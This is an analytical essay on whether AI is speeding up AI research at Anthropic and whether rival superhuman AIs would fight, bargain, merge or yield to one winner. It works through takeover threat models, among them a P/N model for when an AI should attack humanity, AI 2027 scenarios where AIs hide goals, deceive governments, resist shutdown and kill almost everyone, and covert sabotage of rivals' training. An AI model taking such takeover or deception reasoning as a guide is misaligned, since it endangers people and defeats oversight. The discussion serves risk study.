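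Suppose Anthropic has twice as much computing power for experiments as its old trend implied. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli estimates that this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. It would also halve the labour multiplier required in Cotra's second step, from a range of 4–9 to 2–4.5. If the true acceleration is also 1.4, the figure METR got with all developers included, AI needs to multiply labour by only 1.3 to 1.6, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Two debatable inputs, experiment compute and the true acceleration, therefore account for most of the difference between a modest effect and a very large one. Anthropic has published neither its experiment compute nor the evidence that led METR to prefer a figure above 1.4.

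If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be partly responsible for the speed-up. But a company can shift computing power to experiments only until its other uses have none to spare, while better models could keep adding labour for much longer.

Anthropic may also have been late to benefit from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that now includes a reply to METR's report, points out that the best scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when they also began to rise about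 twice as fast. The best scores overall are not now rising at four times their original pace, as they should be if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning.

This account would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone, because other developers' progress sped up during METR's baseline period and made the baseline steeper. It also fits METR's view that something other than AI mattered in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured a non-AI explanation, but Anthropic redacted the name of the factor. However, nostalgebraist's argument rests mainly on the timing and size of the two accelerations, while METR saw far more evidence and still concluded that by October 2026 AI was the larger cause. Nobody else can examine that evidence, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgement.

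A third possibility is that part of the acceleration was a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph in several ways, finds that a sudden gain with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits the scores quite well. A jump puts a company ahead without making its later progress faster, so treating it as part of the trend makes the predicted dates too early. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. The year would then be less impressive than METR describes, but the trend would be more worrying because the pace would still be rising. The error bars are wide enough that all of these patterns could be noise.

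Hiring probably contributed as well. Of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned it, and one called it probably the biggest factor.

### What researchers say AI is worth to them

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without, yet on average they overestimated the tools' effect on their time by 40 percentage points. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is now weak evidence about current tools, but people may well still overestimate the time they save. In a later survey (METR, 2026), METR's own staff, who know about this result, gave the lowest estimates of any group studied.

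Tadepalli was himself tempted to claim a large speed-up after writing his first review of METR's report in eight hours. He thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold gain, but this was a single burst of work that suited AI. He also suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages large answers, because someone willing to report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%.

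Counting output can also overstate productivity gains, because when code is easier to produce, people write code they would not have bothered with before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

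In a survey it published on 18 November, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount.

Converting these answers into an uplift requires a rule for how much extra staff speed up research. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so quadrupling the team doubles its speed. If a team with the newest AI can lose 40% of its members and do as well as before, the AI has the same effect as multiplying its headcount by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. The square root of 1.67 is about 1.3, which is Tadepalli's estimate of the uplift. The answer about computing power gives nearly the same result.

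The rule also shows how extreme the higher estimates are. In his first review, Tadepalli used an uplift of seven, which is equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. With Cotra's tenfold uplift, the figure would be 99%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to such a trade, and it does seem unlikely, since the company is still hiring.

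An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 10–12% in Greenblatt's model. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, though not by much, and there are good reasons to treat 1.3 as low. It excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave. The median researcher may also gain less than the few whose ideas matter most, and OpenAI, where the survey was done, may get less from its AI than Anthropic does. People might refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, but those reasons would apply less to computing power, and their answer about computing power was just as modest.

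### Google DeepMind's return to the frontier

Google DeepMind's recent success is a further reason to doubt that AI assistance is already decisive. Tadepalli says the company's results on research automation resemble OpenAI's more than METR's account of Anthropic. Even so, the newest Gemini models have roughly caught up with the leading companies' public models.

Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tadepalli and others had written DeepMind off because the two leaders also seemed to have better internal models, which should have let them pull further ahead. Instead, the public gap narrowed. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind probably still trails on internal models, but argues that the public gap should have widened if AI were rapidly improving itself at the leading companies. However, a follower can copy methods that others have shown to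 work, and Google owns an enormous amount of computing power.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the speed-up might stop there. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's evidence strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research. He has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, a separate conclusion that people often conflate with the first.

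He asks whether AI improving AI can keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. He divides the loop into three stages. A higher score on the capabilities index gives a company more research labour, the added labour increases its total research effort, and the added effort raises the score again.

Whether progress accelerates depends on all three stages together. Suppose each ten-point gain multiplies research labour by four, and that labour and computing power matter equally, so total effort doubles. If each gain takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, so successive gains take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7. But if each gain takes three times as much effort as the last, progress slows despite the same help from AI, and successive gains take 12, 18 and 27 months.

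**From a higher score to more labour.** Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to believe. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and METR reports that research labour grew far more in that time than he would have expected. His new view depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration. If Tadepalli's low estimates are closer to the truth, this stage is weaker and Davidson has less reason to change his mind.

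A shortage of computing power could break the loop by preventing extra labour from producing much more research effort. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, doing the rest instantly would only double its speed. Cotra's estimate that methods are improving two to three times as fast would then be at or beyond the limit, unless researchers found ways to learn more from each experiment. Davidson agrees that METR's report is evidence against the most extreme version of this argument, which holds that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster.

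He finds a milder version more plausible, in which computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. Nothing at Anthropic has tested whether that limit exists. Cotra's square-root formula has no such limit, since a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the pace, however few experiments each researcher can run. The formula could be accurate for 2026 but badly wrong at the speeds that matter for an intelligence explosion.

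Some algorithms may also work, or be shown to work, only in very large training runs. A million automated researchers with the same hardware could then run out of things to discover until the next data centre opened. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which Davidson considers weak evidence against this worry. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

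AI labour uses computing power too. dprkay reads a graph from OpenAI as showing that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of AI use used $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, four more doublings would bring it to $12,000 a day per researcher at that level. More efficient models would help, but at some point every extra AI worker takes hardware away from experiments.

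**From more effort to a higher score.** Davidson has become slightly more optimistic about this stage, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from a given amount of research producing more improvement than he expected. The less credit sceptics give AI for adding labour, the more of the faster progress they must attribute to research having become more productive, which also strengthens the loop. The one other explanation Davidson allows is that hiring or computing power for experiments grew faster than before, which is what Tadepalli thinks happened.

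Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Progress could still be fast even if the speed-up did not compound. If automating research made progress five times faster and the pace then stayed constant, ten years of progress at the old pace would take two. That would be fast enough for some early forecasts of AGI, but not for those that assume each speed-up leads to a bigger one.

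### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The easiest test would be to ask Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's question. Uplifts of 10 and 1.3 imply such different answers that even a rough survey could tell them apart. But it would have to be better than Anthropic's earlier surveys. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse response options, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.

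Anthropic could also publish the ratio of its current computing power for experiments to the level its old trend would have predicted. That single number would probably give competitors little help. If it were close to 1, Tadepalli's main objection would fail. If it were 2 or more, Cotra's estimate of AI's contribution would have to fall by at least half.

A controlled trial would give better evidence of uplift than any survey, but such trials have become difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR repeated its 2025 study, it lost programmers who did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. A company could keep such programmers in a trial by giving a new internal model to a random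 half of its research teams a month before the others, because nobody would have to give up AI altogether. But a month may be too short to show whether the teams with early access found better methods or only wrote more code and ran more experiments. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind such measures of activity.

Public contests let us observe research done under a fixed computing budget. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. METR has classified the improvements by whether they came from people or AI agents. If agents began to set most of the records, and the records fell faster as a result, that would be evidence about the parts of the loop that Davidson cares about. A method that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one, so a negative result would be weaker evidence about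 what happens at Anthropic.

The capabilities index will eventually show whether the speed-up is compounding. AI assistance and late reasoning training can each explain a one-time steepening of the line, but the line would keep getting steeper only if the contribution from AI, or from some other input, kept growing. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's score would rise by 14 or 15 points in six months. If its pace climbed steadily from twice the old rate to three times over the same period, the score would rise by about 19. A gap of four or five points may be too small to see clearly with such wide error bars, and a growing number of scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are already near-perfect. After a year of the same acceleration, the gap would be about four times as large. By then, if the earliest forecasts are right, a superhuman AI researcher would exist or be close.

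## The case that rival AI systems will fight

If AI progress keeps accelerating, several companies may build extremely powerful systems within months of each other. People who worry about AI often expect such a system to turn against humanity, because people could switch it off or use resources that it wants. The same reasoning applies between AI systems, perhaps with more force, since another AI could be a more dangerous obstacle than any group of people. The argument that they will fight usually runs as follows:

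1. Several powerful AI systems exist at the same time.
2. Their goals are incompatible and unlimited, so none of them can ever have enough resources.
3. Each system can destroy or cripple the others.
4. Some systems are growing faster than others, so waiting helps the fast growers and hurts the rest.
5. Therefore, each system has a reason to strike first.

The conclusion also applies to fast-growing systems. They would rather wait, but they know that waiting would leave slower rivals worse off, so they may attack first to avoid being attacked.

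### Paperclips and pencils

In the standard example, one AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and another's is to make as many pencils as possible. No amount is ever enough for either, so they eventually compete for every mine, factory and power station on Earth. Even a small difference in goals could make two systems enemies, because an AI that values only steel paperclips gains nothing from a world full of plastic ones. If a company retrains its paperclip maker to prefer red clips to blue, the old version has a reason to stop the new one from replacing it. The number of rivals could therefore grow quickly even if only a few companies build AI.

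Real systems may never have goals this simple or absolute, but the argument doesn't depend on unlimited goals. Two systems could fight over control of one data centre, and even systems that want nothing from each other could see each other as threats. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that advanced AIs in general would tend to arm themselves, either to fight possible rivals or to bargain from a stronger position. They think even a benevolent AI could become a military one.

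Unlimited goals are also not enough to cause a war. Suppose the paperclip maker has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. It can expect to get 40% of today's resources by fighting, so it should prefer an agreement that gives it half. The pencil maker is in the same position. People who argue that rivalry will lead to war must also assume, though they often don't say so, that the systems can't reach an agreement both can rely on.

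The argument needs that premise. It also needs at least two powerful systems that exist or soon will. They must want incompatible things or fear each other, and at least one must be able to seriously harm the other. The argument doesn't require unequal growth, because two systems that grow equally fast could still fight if attacking first gave a large advantage, or if each wrongly expected the other to back down. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives reasons to think reliable agreements will be hardest to reach early on, because AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make binding promises.

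### Why a weak system might attack first

An AI that aims to take over the world has to decide when to try. In a simple model, it must defeat humanity first and its AI rivals afterwards. If its chance of defeating humanity is P, and N equally strong systems (including itself) would then compete for control, its chance of final victory is P/N. As it waits, P rises because it becomes more capable, but N also rises because more rivals appear.

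Suppose a system's chance of defeating humanity, P, starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of systems, N, starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The system should wait a little over six and a half years, until it is certain to defeat humanity. By then there are about 15 systems, so its chance of final victory is about 7%, up from 1% at the start. A riskier plan with only a 50% chance against humanity might be better still if it were ready in three years, when there would be three or four systems and the chance of final victory would be about 15%.

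If the growth rates are swapped, so that P grows by half every year and N doubles, the chance of final victory falls from 1% to 0.75% after one year and keeps falling. The system should then attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. The same holds if P starts at one in a million. In this model, the systems that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack early.

Conflict between rival AI systems would be fairly good news for human survival. If most systems improved slowly, people would see a series of failed attacks and could tighten security or stop building AI. Systems might also report each other, since exposing a rival weakens it and earns human trust. If one system came close to victory, the others would have a reason to help people stop it. A system would struggle to prepare in secret for decades before taking over, the scenario described in some accounts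 of AI risk.

But the model is much less reassuring if AI research speeds up as much as the earliest AGI forecasts assume. A system that improves very fast gains by waiting until it is strong, so it gives no early warning, and it may win before any rivals appear. The reassuring result therefore depends on progress being slow or takeover being very difficult. Cutting off the electricity that every AI needs would itself be a catastrophe, because although humanity lived without it for thousands of years, eight billion people now depend on it for food and clean water.

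The model also assumes that an AI gets nothing unless it wins everything. If people could credibly promise 2% of the world's resources to any AI that revealed its plans, an AI with a 1% chance of final victory should accept, even if its goals were unlimited.

Some systems might form an alliance, share what they know until they were sure of defeating humanity, and only then turn on each other. This would be worse for people than facing a single AI, since the allies could correct each other's mistakes. But an alliance between systems that all intend to destroy each other is unlikely to last. Suppose two allies each have a 50% chance of final victory if both wait. A surprise attack by one raises its chance to 55% and cuts the other's to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Each system is then better off attacking whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both waited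 than if both attacked.

The reasoning depends on the numbers. If a surprise attack left the attacker with a 45% chance, perhaps because the fighting alerted people, each system would do better to wait if it expected the other to wait.

One objection is that such systems could agree on a "values handshake", combining their goals according to their strength. A maker of red paperclips and a maker of blue ones might agree to make 70% red and 30% blue, or to make only purple ones. Critics reply that human superpowers can't guarantee world peace by signing a contract, and two AIs would have the same difficulty, since each would keep scheming to get the other's share. The split could also become unacceptable to one side as soon as their relative strength changed.

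People who expect rival AIs to reach agreements point out that humans cannot prove what they intend, whereas AIs might be able to inspect each other's workings. That would help only if an AI's goals were in a form that another AI could read and compare, and they may be spread through its behaviour in a way that nobody can write down. The owners of competing systems would also have commercial reasons to prevent such inspection.

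### One aggressor among many

A single aggressive system could perhaps draw peaceful ones into a war. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) starts with a simpler case, in which one AI decides whether to seize power from people who might shut it down. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If it obeys, it has a 1% chance of being shut down every period, and its future is worth about 50 units. If it seizes power, its future is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses in the takeover. It should therefore seize power if it would lose less than about 49 units by doing so.

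Saklakov argues that there can be no stable peace if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first. He calls this a theorem, although his proof is informal. He also conjectures, but does not prove, that some conflict is unavoidable among several AIs if even one of them would lose nothing by trying to seize power.

His model for one AI also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is much less plausible when other powerful AIs could resist. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown and a takeover has no other downside, the AI in his example needs at least a 51% chance of success to justify an attempt. Rivals that could defeat half of all attempts would therefore remove the incentive. But rivals also make peace more dangerous for the AI. If they raised its risk of destruction from 1% to 5% per period, a 17% chance of success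 would be enough, provided that a successful takeover also removed the rivals. Both calculations are consistent with the conjecture, which covers only AIs that still have nothing to lose by attacking. But they show that a world with several power-hungry AIs could stay peaceful if each was strong enough to deter the others.

The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody takes a more extreme position in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that even if 99% of AIs preferred to cooperate, one AI determined to destroy its rivals would force all the others to strike first. The writer expects that some state or company is bound to build such an AI on purpose, and that after defeating its rivals, the AI would attack humanity because people could always build new rivals.

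This does not follow, because ninety-nine cooperative AIs could join forces against the aggressor, and attacking each other would only weaken them. A. Nobody compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, but that history supports the opposite view at least as well. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

A. Nobody also expects a war between AIs to be almost invisible, with advanced systems failing for no apparent reason. The P/N model instead predicts many clumsy attacks that everyone would notice, if AIs improve slowly. Such attacks would be strong evidence for that model. Complex software often fails for ordinary reasons, so unexplained failures would be poor evidence for a hidden war.

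### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a detailed story about how such a conflict might develop. In one ending of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a single American company is far ahead and shuts down its dangerous model without resistance. In the new story, two American competitors are only a month behind the leader, and the dangerous model resists.

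The author also assumes that giving an AI the intended goals is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, that the American government reacts more competently, and that AIs are better at persuading people. The story is set in 2027 so that readers can compare it with the earlier one. The author thinks many of the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves at that stage than on the year.

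In the story, the leading company builds Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research and secretly has its own goals. A copy reaches China and allies with the leading Chinese model, Deep-1, which also has its own goals and later becomes Deep-2. The two American competitors merge, and their model, Elara-3, mostly shares its makers' goals.

After a memo about Agent-4's behaviour leaks, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders the leading company to shut Agent-4 down. The government later transfers most of that company's computing power to the merged company. However, over a dozen governments that don't want to depend on the United States start using copies of Agent-4, which gains control of many of their weapons.

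In December 2027 Iranian drones attack one of the merged company's data centres, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect that chance to fall because the United States has more computing power and is improving Elara-3 quickly. They are in the same position as the slow growers in the P/N model, but they use the threat of an attack to bargain.

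The three AIs agree that Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to look after for the United States and its allies. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Until Consensus-1 is ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors check what remains.

None of the AIs wins outright, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 get far more than their strength would justify, because they are willing to cause a disaster and Elara-3 wants to prevent one. If Elara-3 cared only about its expected share of space, it wouldn't give up 75% of it to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything. It accepts the deal because a war would kill many people and because, like the people it serves, it prefers a small but certain share to a gamble.

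The author thinks close competition has mixed effects. It gives companies less time for safety work, but it also leads them to release powerful models sooner, which alerts the public and the government. It produces a greater variety of AIs, which makes it more likely that at least one has the goals its makers intended and also that at least one does not. AIs that share human goals have human support and don't have to maintain a lie, but their opponents can break laws and harm people without permission.

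One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the deal was believable, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove how dangerous they were by revealing hidden weapons. The author replied that the two systems planned to attack at once if there was no deal, so Elara-3 would have no time to use what it had learned. Another reader doubted that Deep-1 would risk an alliance with the more capable Agent-4. The author answered that Deep-1 was about to lose to the Americans anyway and could persuade its Chinese operators to shut Agent-4 down, but conceded that a more gradual merger would have been more rational. A third reader thought the story neglected attacks on chip factories, and the author agreed that an attack on Taiwan was plausible.

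The author considers it just as plausible that the deal fails and a world war follows, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won.

Although a story can't show how likely its events are, this one shows a gap in the simplest version of the argument that rival AIs will fight. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have different goals but become allies because each would lose alone. Most of the violence comes from governments, not from AIs attacking each other.

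### Fighting on orders

AI systems could also fight because their owners tell them to, even if no AI has goals of its own. States already meet several of the conditions for such a conflict, since they have conflicting interests, can hurt each other, and have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Companies are more constrained, because one that ordered its AI to sabotage a competitor could face legal action.

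Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that leaders will want AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's. They therefore expect states seeking more influence to be behind the most powerful systems, so even a perfectly obedient AI could be built for conflict. They also expect AIs that don't prioritize gaining power to lose influence to those that do.

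A government's AI might also start a fight that the government didn't order. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of an AGI assigned to cyber defence, which might attack any system it considered potentially hostile. If a rival's AI had the same instructions, each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Hammond and colleagues warn that delegating decisions to AI could make conflicts faster and larger, and that AIs might extort concessions by hacking the systems a rival depends on. But they point out that a reliable AI could weigh more information than a human commander and might avoid some of the errors that cause wars to escalate.

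Competition between groups of people could draw an AI into conflict even if it does not seek one. Saklakov suggests that if one faction fears that another will use an AI against it, it may try to win over that AI or build its own.

States might also go to war over AI before either side has a superintelligent system. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because a state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win.

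They also see reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading AI countries are the United States and China. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. That view would be harder to hold if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Evidence like METR's report on Anthropic may therefore help governments prepare for powerful AI but also give a rival more reason to consider an attack.

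## The case that AI systems will bargain, merge or yield to a single winner

The prediction that rival AIs will go to war depends on the assumption that they can't reach an agreement they can rely on. Some people reject this assumption because they expect AIs to make binding deals far more easily than humans can. Others expect one AI to win before any rival is strong enough to resist it, or many AIs to survive and keep one another in check. Each of these outcomes would avoid a long war, but people could still do very badly.

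### Trading and merging

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds another, since the owners must watch managers who have interests of their own.

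Dai thinks two AIs could merge without this lasting burden. They would build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and give it everything they own. Each would need to check the new AI only once, while they were building it. That seems much easier than finding out what code an existing rival is running.

If this is right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. AIs that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking that they had all done so. Dai notes that this process could stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

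### A 60–40 split

Suppose a paperclip maker has a 60% chance of winning a war against a pencil maker, and the war would destroy a quarter of the world's resources. If they fight, the paperclip maker can expect 45% of today's resources and the pencil maker 30%. Both would do better by splitting the resources 60–40, so they agree to build a successor to carry out the split.

They can't simply tell the successor to value each clip at 0.6 and each pencil at 0.4. If a tonne of material makes as many clips as pencils, the successor will get more value from clips and never make a pencil. One solution is to give it a rule about resources, such as using 40% of every mine for pencils. Another is to give it a goal in which each additional clip or pencil adds less value than the last. If every doubling of either product adds the same value before the 0.6 and 0.4 weights are applied, the successor does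 best by using 60% of the material for clips.

Handing over power is also risky, so the two AIs do it gradually, and each machine they convert makes cheating less attractive. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the world's computer hardware. Once the successor runs on 30% of each side's machines, the paperclip maker controls only 42% of all hardware. If it broke the agreement, it would have to fight both the pencil maker and the successor, and could expect about 32% of today's resources instead of 60%. The pencil maker could expect 21% instead of 40%.

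Kokotajlo and colleagues use this mechanism in *AI 2027* and argue that it removes the need for trust. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its machines ran the successor, those machines would help search for the hidden data centres. Nobody can yet build a successor that reliably follows such a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to become easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they want, since a treaty is just another set of goals.

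### The deals in *AI 2027*

In both of the scenario's endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal. In the ending that goes better for people, the American AI, Safer-4, shares its makers' goals, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, doesn't care about China at all. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 this and asks what it will offer in return for cooperation.

The two AIs divide space according to their strength, so Safer-4 gets most of it. DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of space. They then negotiate a peace treaty between the two countries as cover. Under the treaty, both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the two AIs designed to enforce their real agreement. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 gives its own government the cover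 story. Around 2030, the AIs help organise a bloodless coup in China.

In the other ending, neither AI shares its makers' goals. Early in 2028 they agree to support each other against humanity. Each persuades its own country that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains control of new factories and armed forces. In 2029 they propose peace and a joint successor, which they say will help both nations flourish. But the successor inherits the two AIs' goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

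The AIs in this second ending avoid war with each other, but their agreement dooms humanity. Each party to a bargain gets roughly what it has the power to demand, so people who have lost their power get only what some AI wants for them. European states that had fought one another for centuries divided most of Africa among themselves, largely by treaty, and gave Africans almost no say.

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. He compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Similarly, he argues, humanity could live comfortably on what it owned if AIs used the same laws among themselves as they used with people. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that had merged would not need laws among themselves, so they would have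 no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protect people.

He also sees a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could not easily merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, the AIs that people can control may lose out to those they can't.

The AI Futures Project's later story about three close competitors also ends with a Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence that real AIs would build one. The author took the idea from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, and acknowledges that the similarity may reflect a lack of imagination. Even in the story, the AIs aren't entirely confident that their successor has the goals they tried to give it.

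### When the weaker AI can't check the stronger one's work

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that such unequal AIs could build a successor together. A lead of a few months could make one AI so much more capable that the other could not tell whether the design contained a trick. A used-car buyer has a similar problem and offers less because the car may be bad. The weaker AI would want better terms to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might refuse them.

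Merging goals could also take too long, since an AI's values may be hard to separate from the rest of its network. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that the American AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with over 99% accuracy. During that time, people might become suspicious or a newer model might overtake both AIs. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) adds that an AI might deceive others about its code.

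A lottery would let the AIs avoid having to combine their values. In Gatlen's example, a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger one in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker one in control. If they agreed to delete one AI at random, with an 80% chance that the stronger one survived, both would double their chances. But somebody would have to make sure the loser was deleted, and no third party would be powerful enough to do it.

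These objections weaken Dai's proposal more than they weaken the deal between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2. A successor that enforces a border doesn't need to understand what either side wants to do with its territory, so nobody has to extract either side's values. The weaker AI would still have to check that the successor was impartial.

Developers might eventually build AIs whose goals are easier to read and combine, and those AIs might do better because they could cooperate. But this would take time, so it might not help the earliest powerful AIs.

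### One AI wins first

An AI needs to make credible promises only if it cares how others will treat it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an AI that promises Alice a reward for her help. Alice refuses because she knows the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has helped. The AI could solve this problem by changing its own goals so that it hated breaking promises. The change would leave it better off by its original goals, provided that Alice could see at least part of it. But an AI that was quickly becoming more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to bind itself.

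Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a powerful AI, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone followed and helped to enforce.

Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He set no date, and a peaceful merger like the one Dai describes would count as a singleton, so he wasn't predicting that the first AGI will conquer the world.

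He gave several reasons. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international organisations, and this trend might continue until there was one authority. Better surveillance and lie detection would make such an authority easier to maintain. A breakthrough in AI could also give one group a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. A leading AI could do this covertly by breaking into its rivals' computers and adding small errors to their training code, so that their new models came out worse and nobody knew why.

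A good singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. But if a singleton turned bad, the whole civilisation would too. When a country ruins its own economy today, its neighbours can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton, which might use its security technology to stay in power forever.

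An AI that tries to become a singleton could also start the war that proponents of this view expect it to avoid. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that nuclear-armed states might attack first if they expected an AI to take permanent control. An AI is therefore most likely to win without a war if it acts too quickly or secretly for others to respond, which probably requires a large lead.

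### Many AIs in balance

If one AI began to pull ahead, the others might join forces against it, as players of strategy games often do before the leader gains enough territory to become unbeatable. But such alliances don't always form. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could probably defeat the strongest one together, but they rarely try.

If several AIs did survive, trustworthy ones might protect people from dangerous ones. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that having several AIs would probably be safer than having a single ruler. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, people would have a 10% chance of a good outcome under one ruling AI. In a large population of AIs, about 10% would share those values, and people might survive by joining a coalition with them, as small states do in international politics.

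Whether this helps depends on how many trustworthy AIs it takes to protect people. The table gives the chance of having enough if each AI has an independent 10% chance of being trustworthy.

| Number of AIs | One trustworthy AI is enough | At least 20% must be trustworthy | At least 30% must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

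If a small minority of AIs can protect people, it's much better to have many AIs than one, but if it takes 30% of them, a single AI is the better gamble. The share required depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Societies cope with some criminals because most people obey the law and one criminal can do only limited damage, but a single rogue AI with an unstoppable weapon could destroy humanity.

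The table also assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. Rival companies use similar training methods, so their AIs may succeed or fail together. If they always did, every figure in the table would be 10%.

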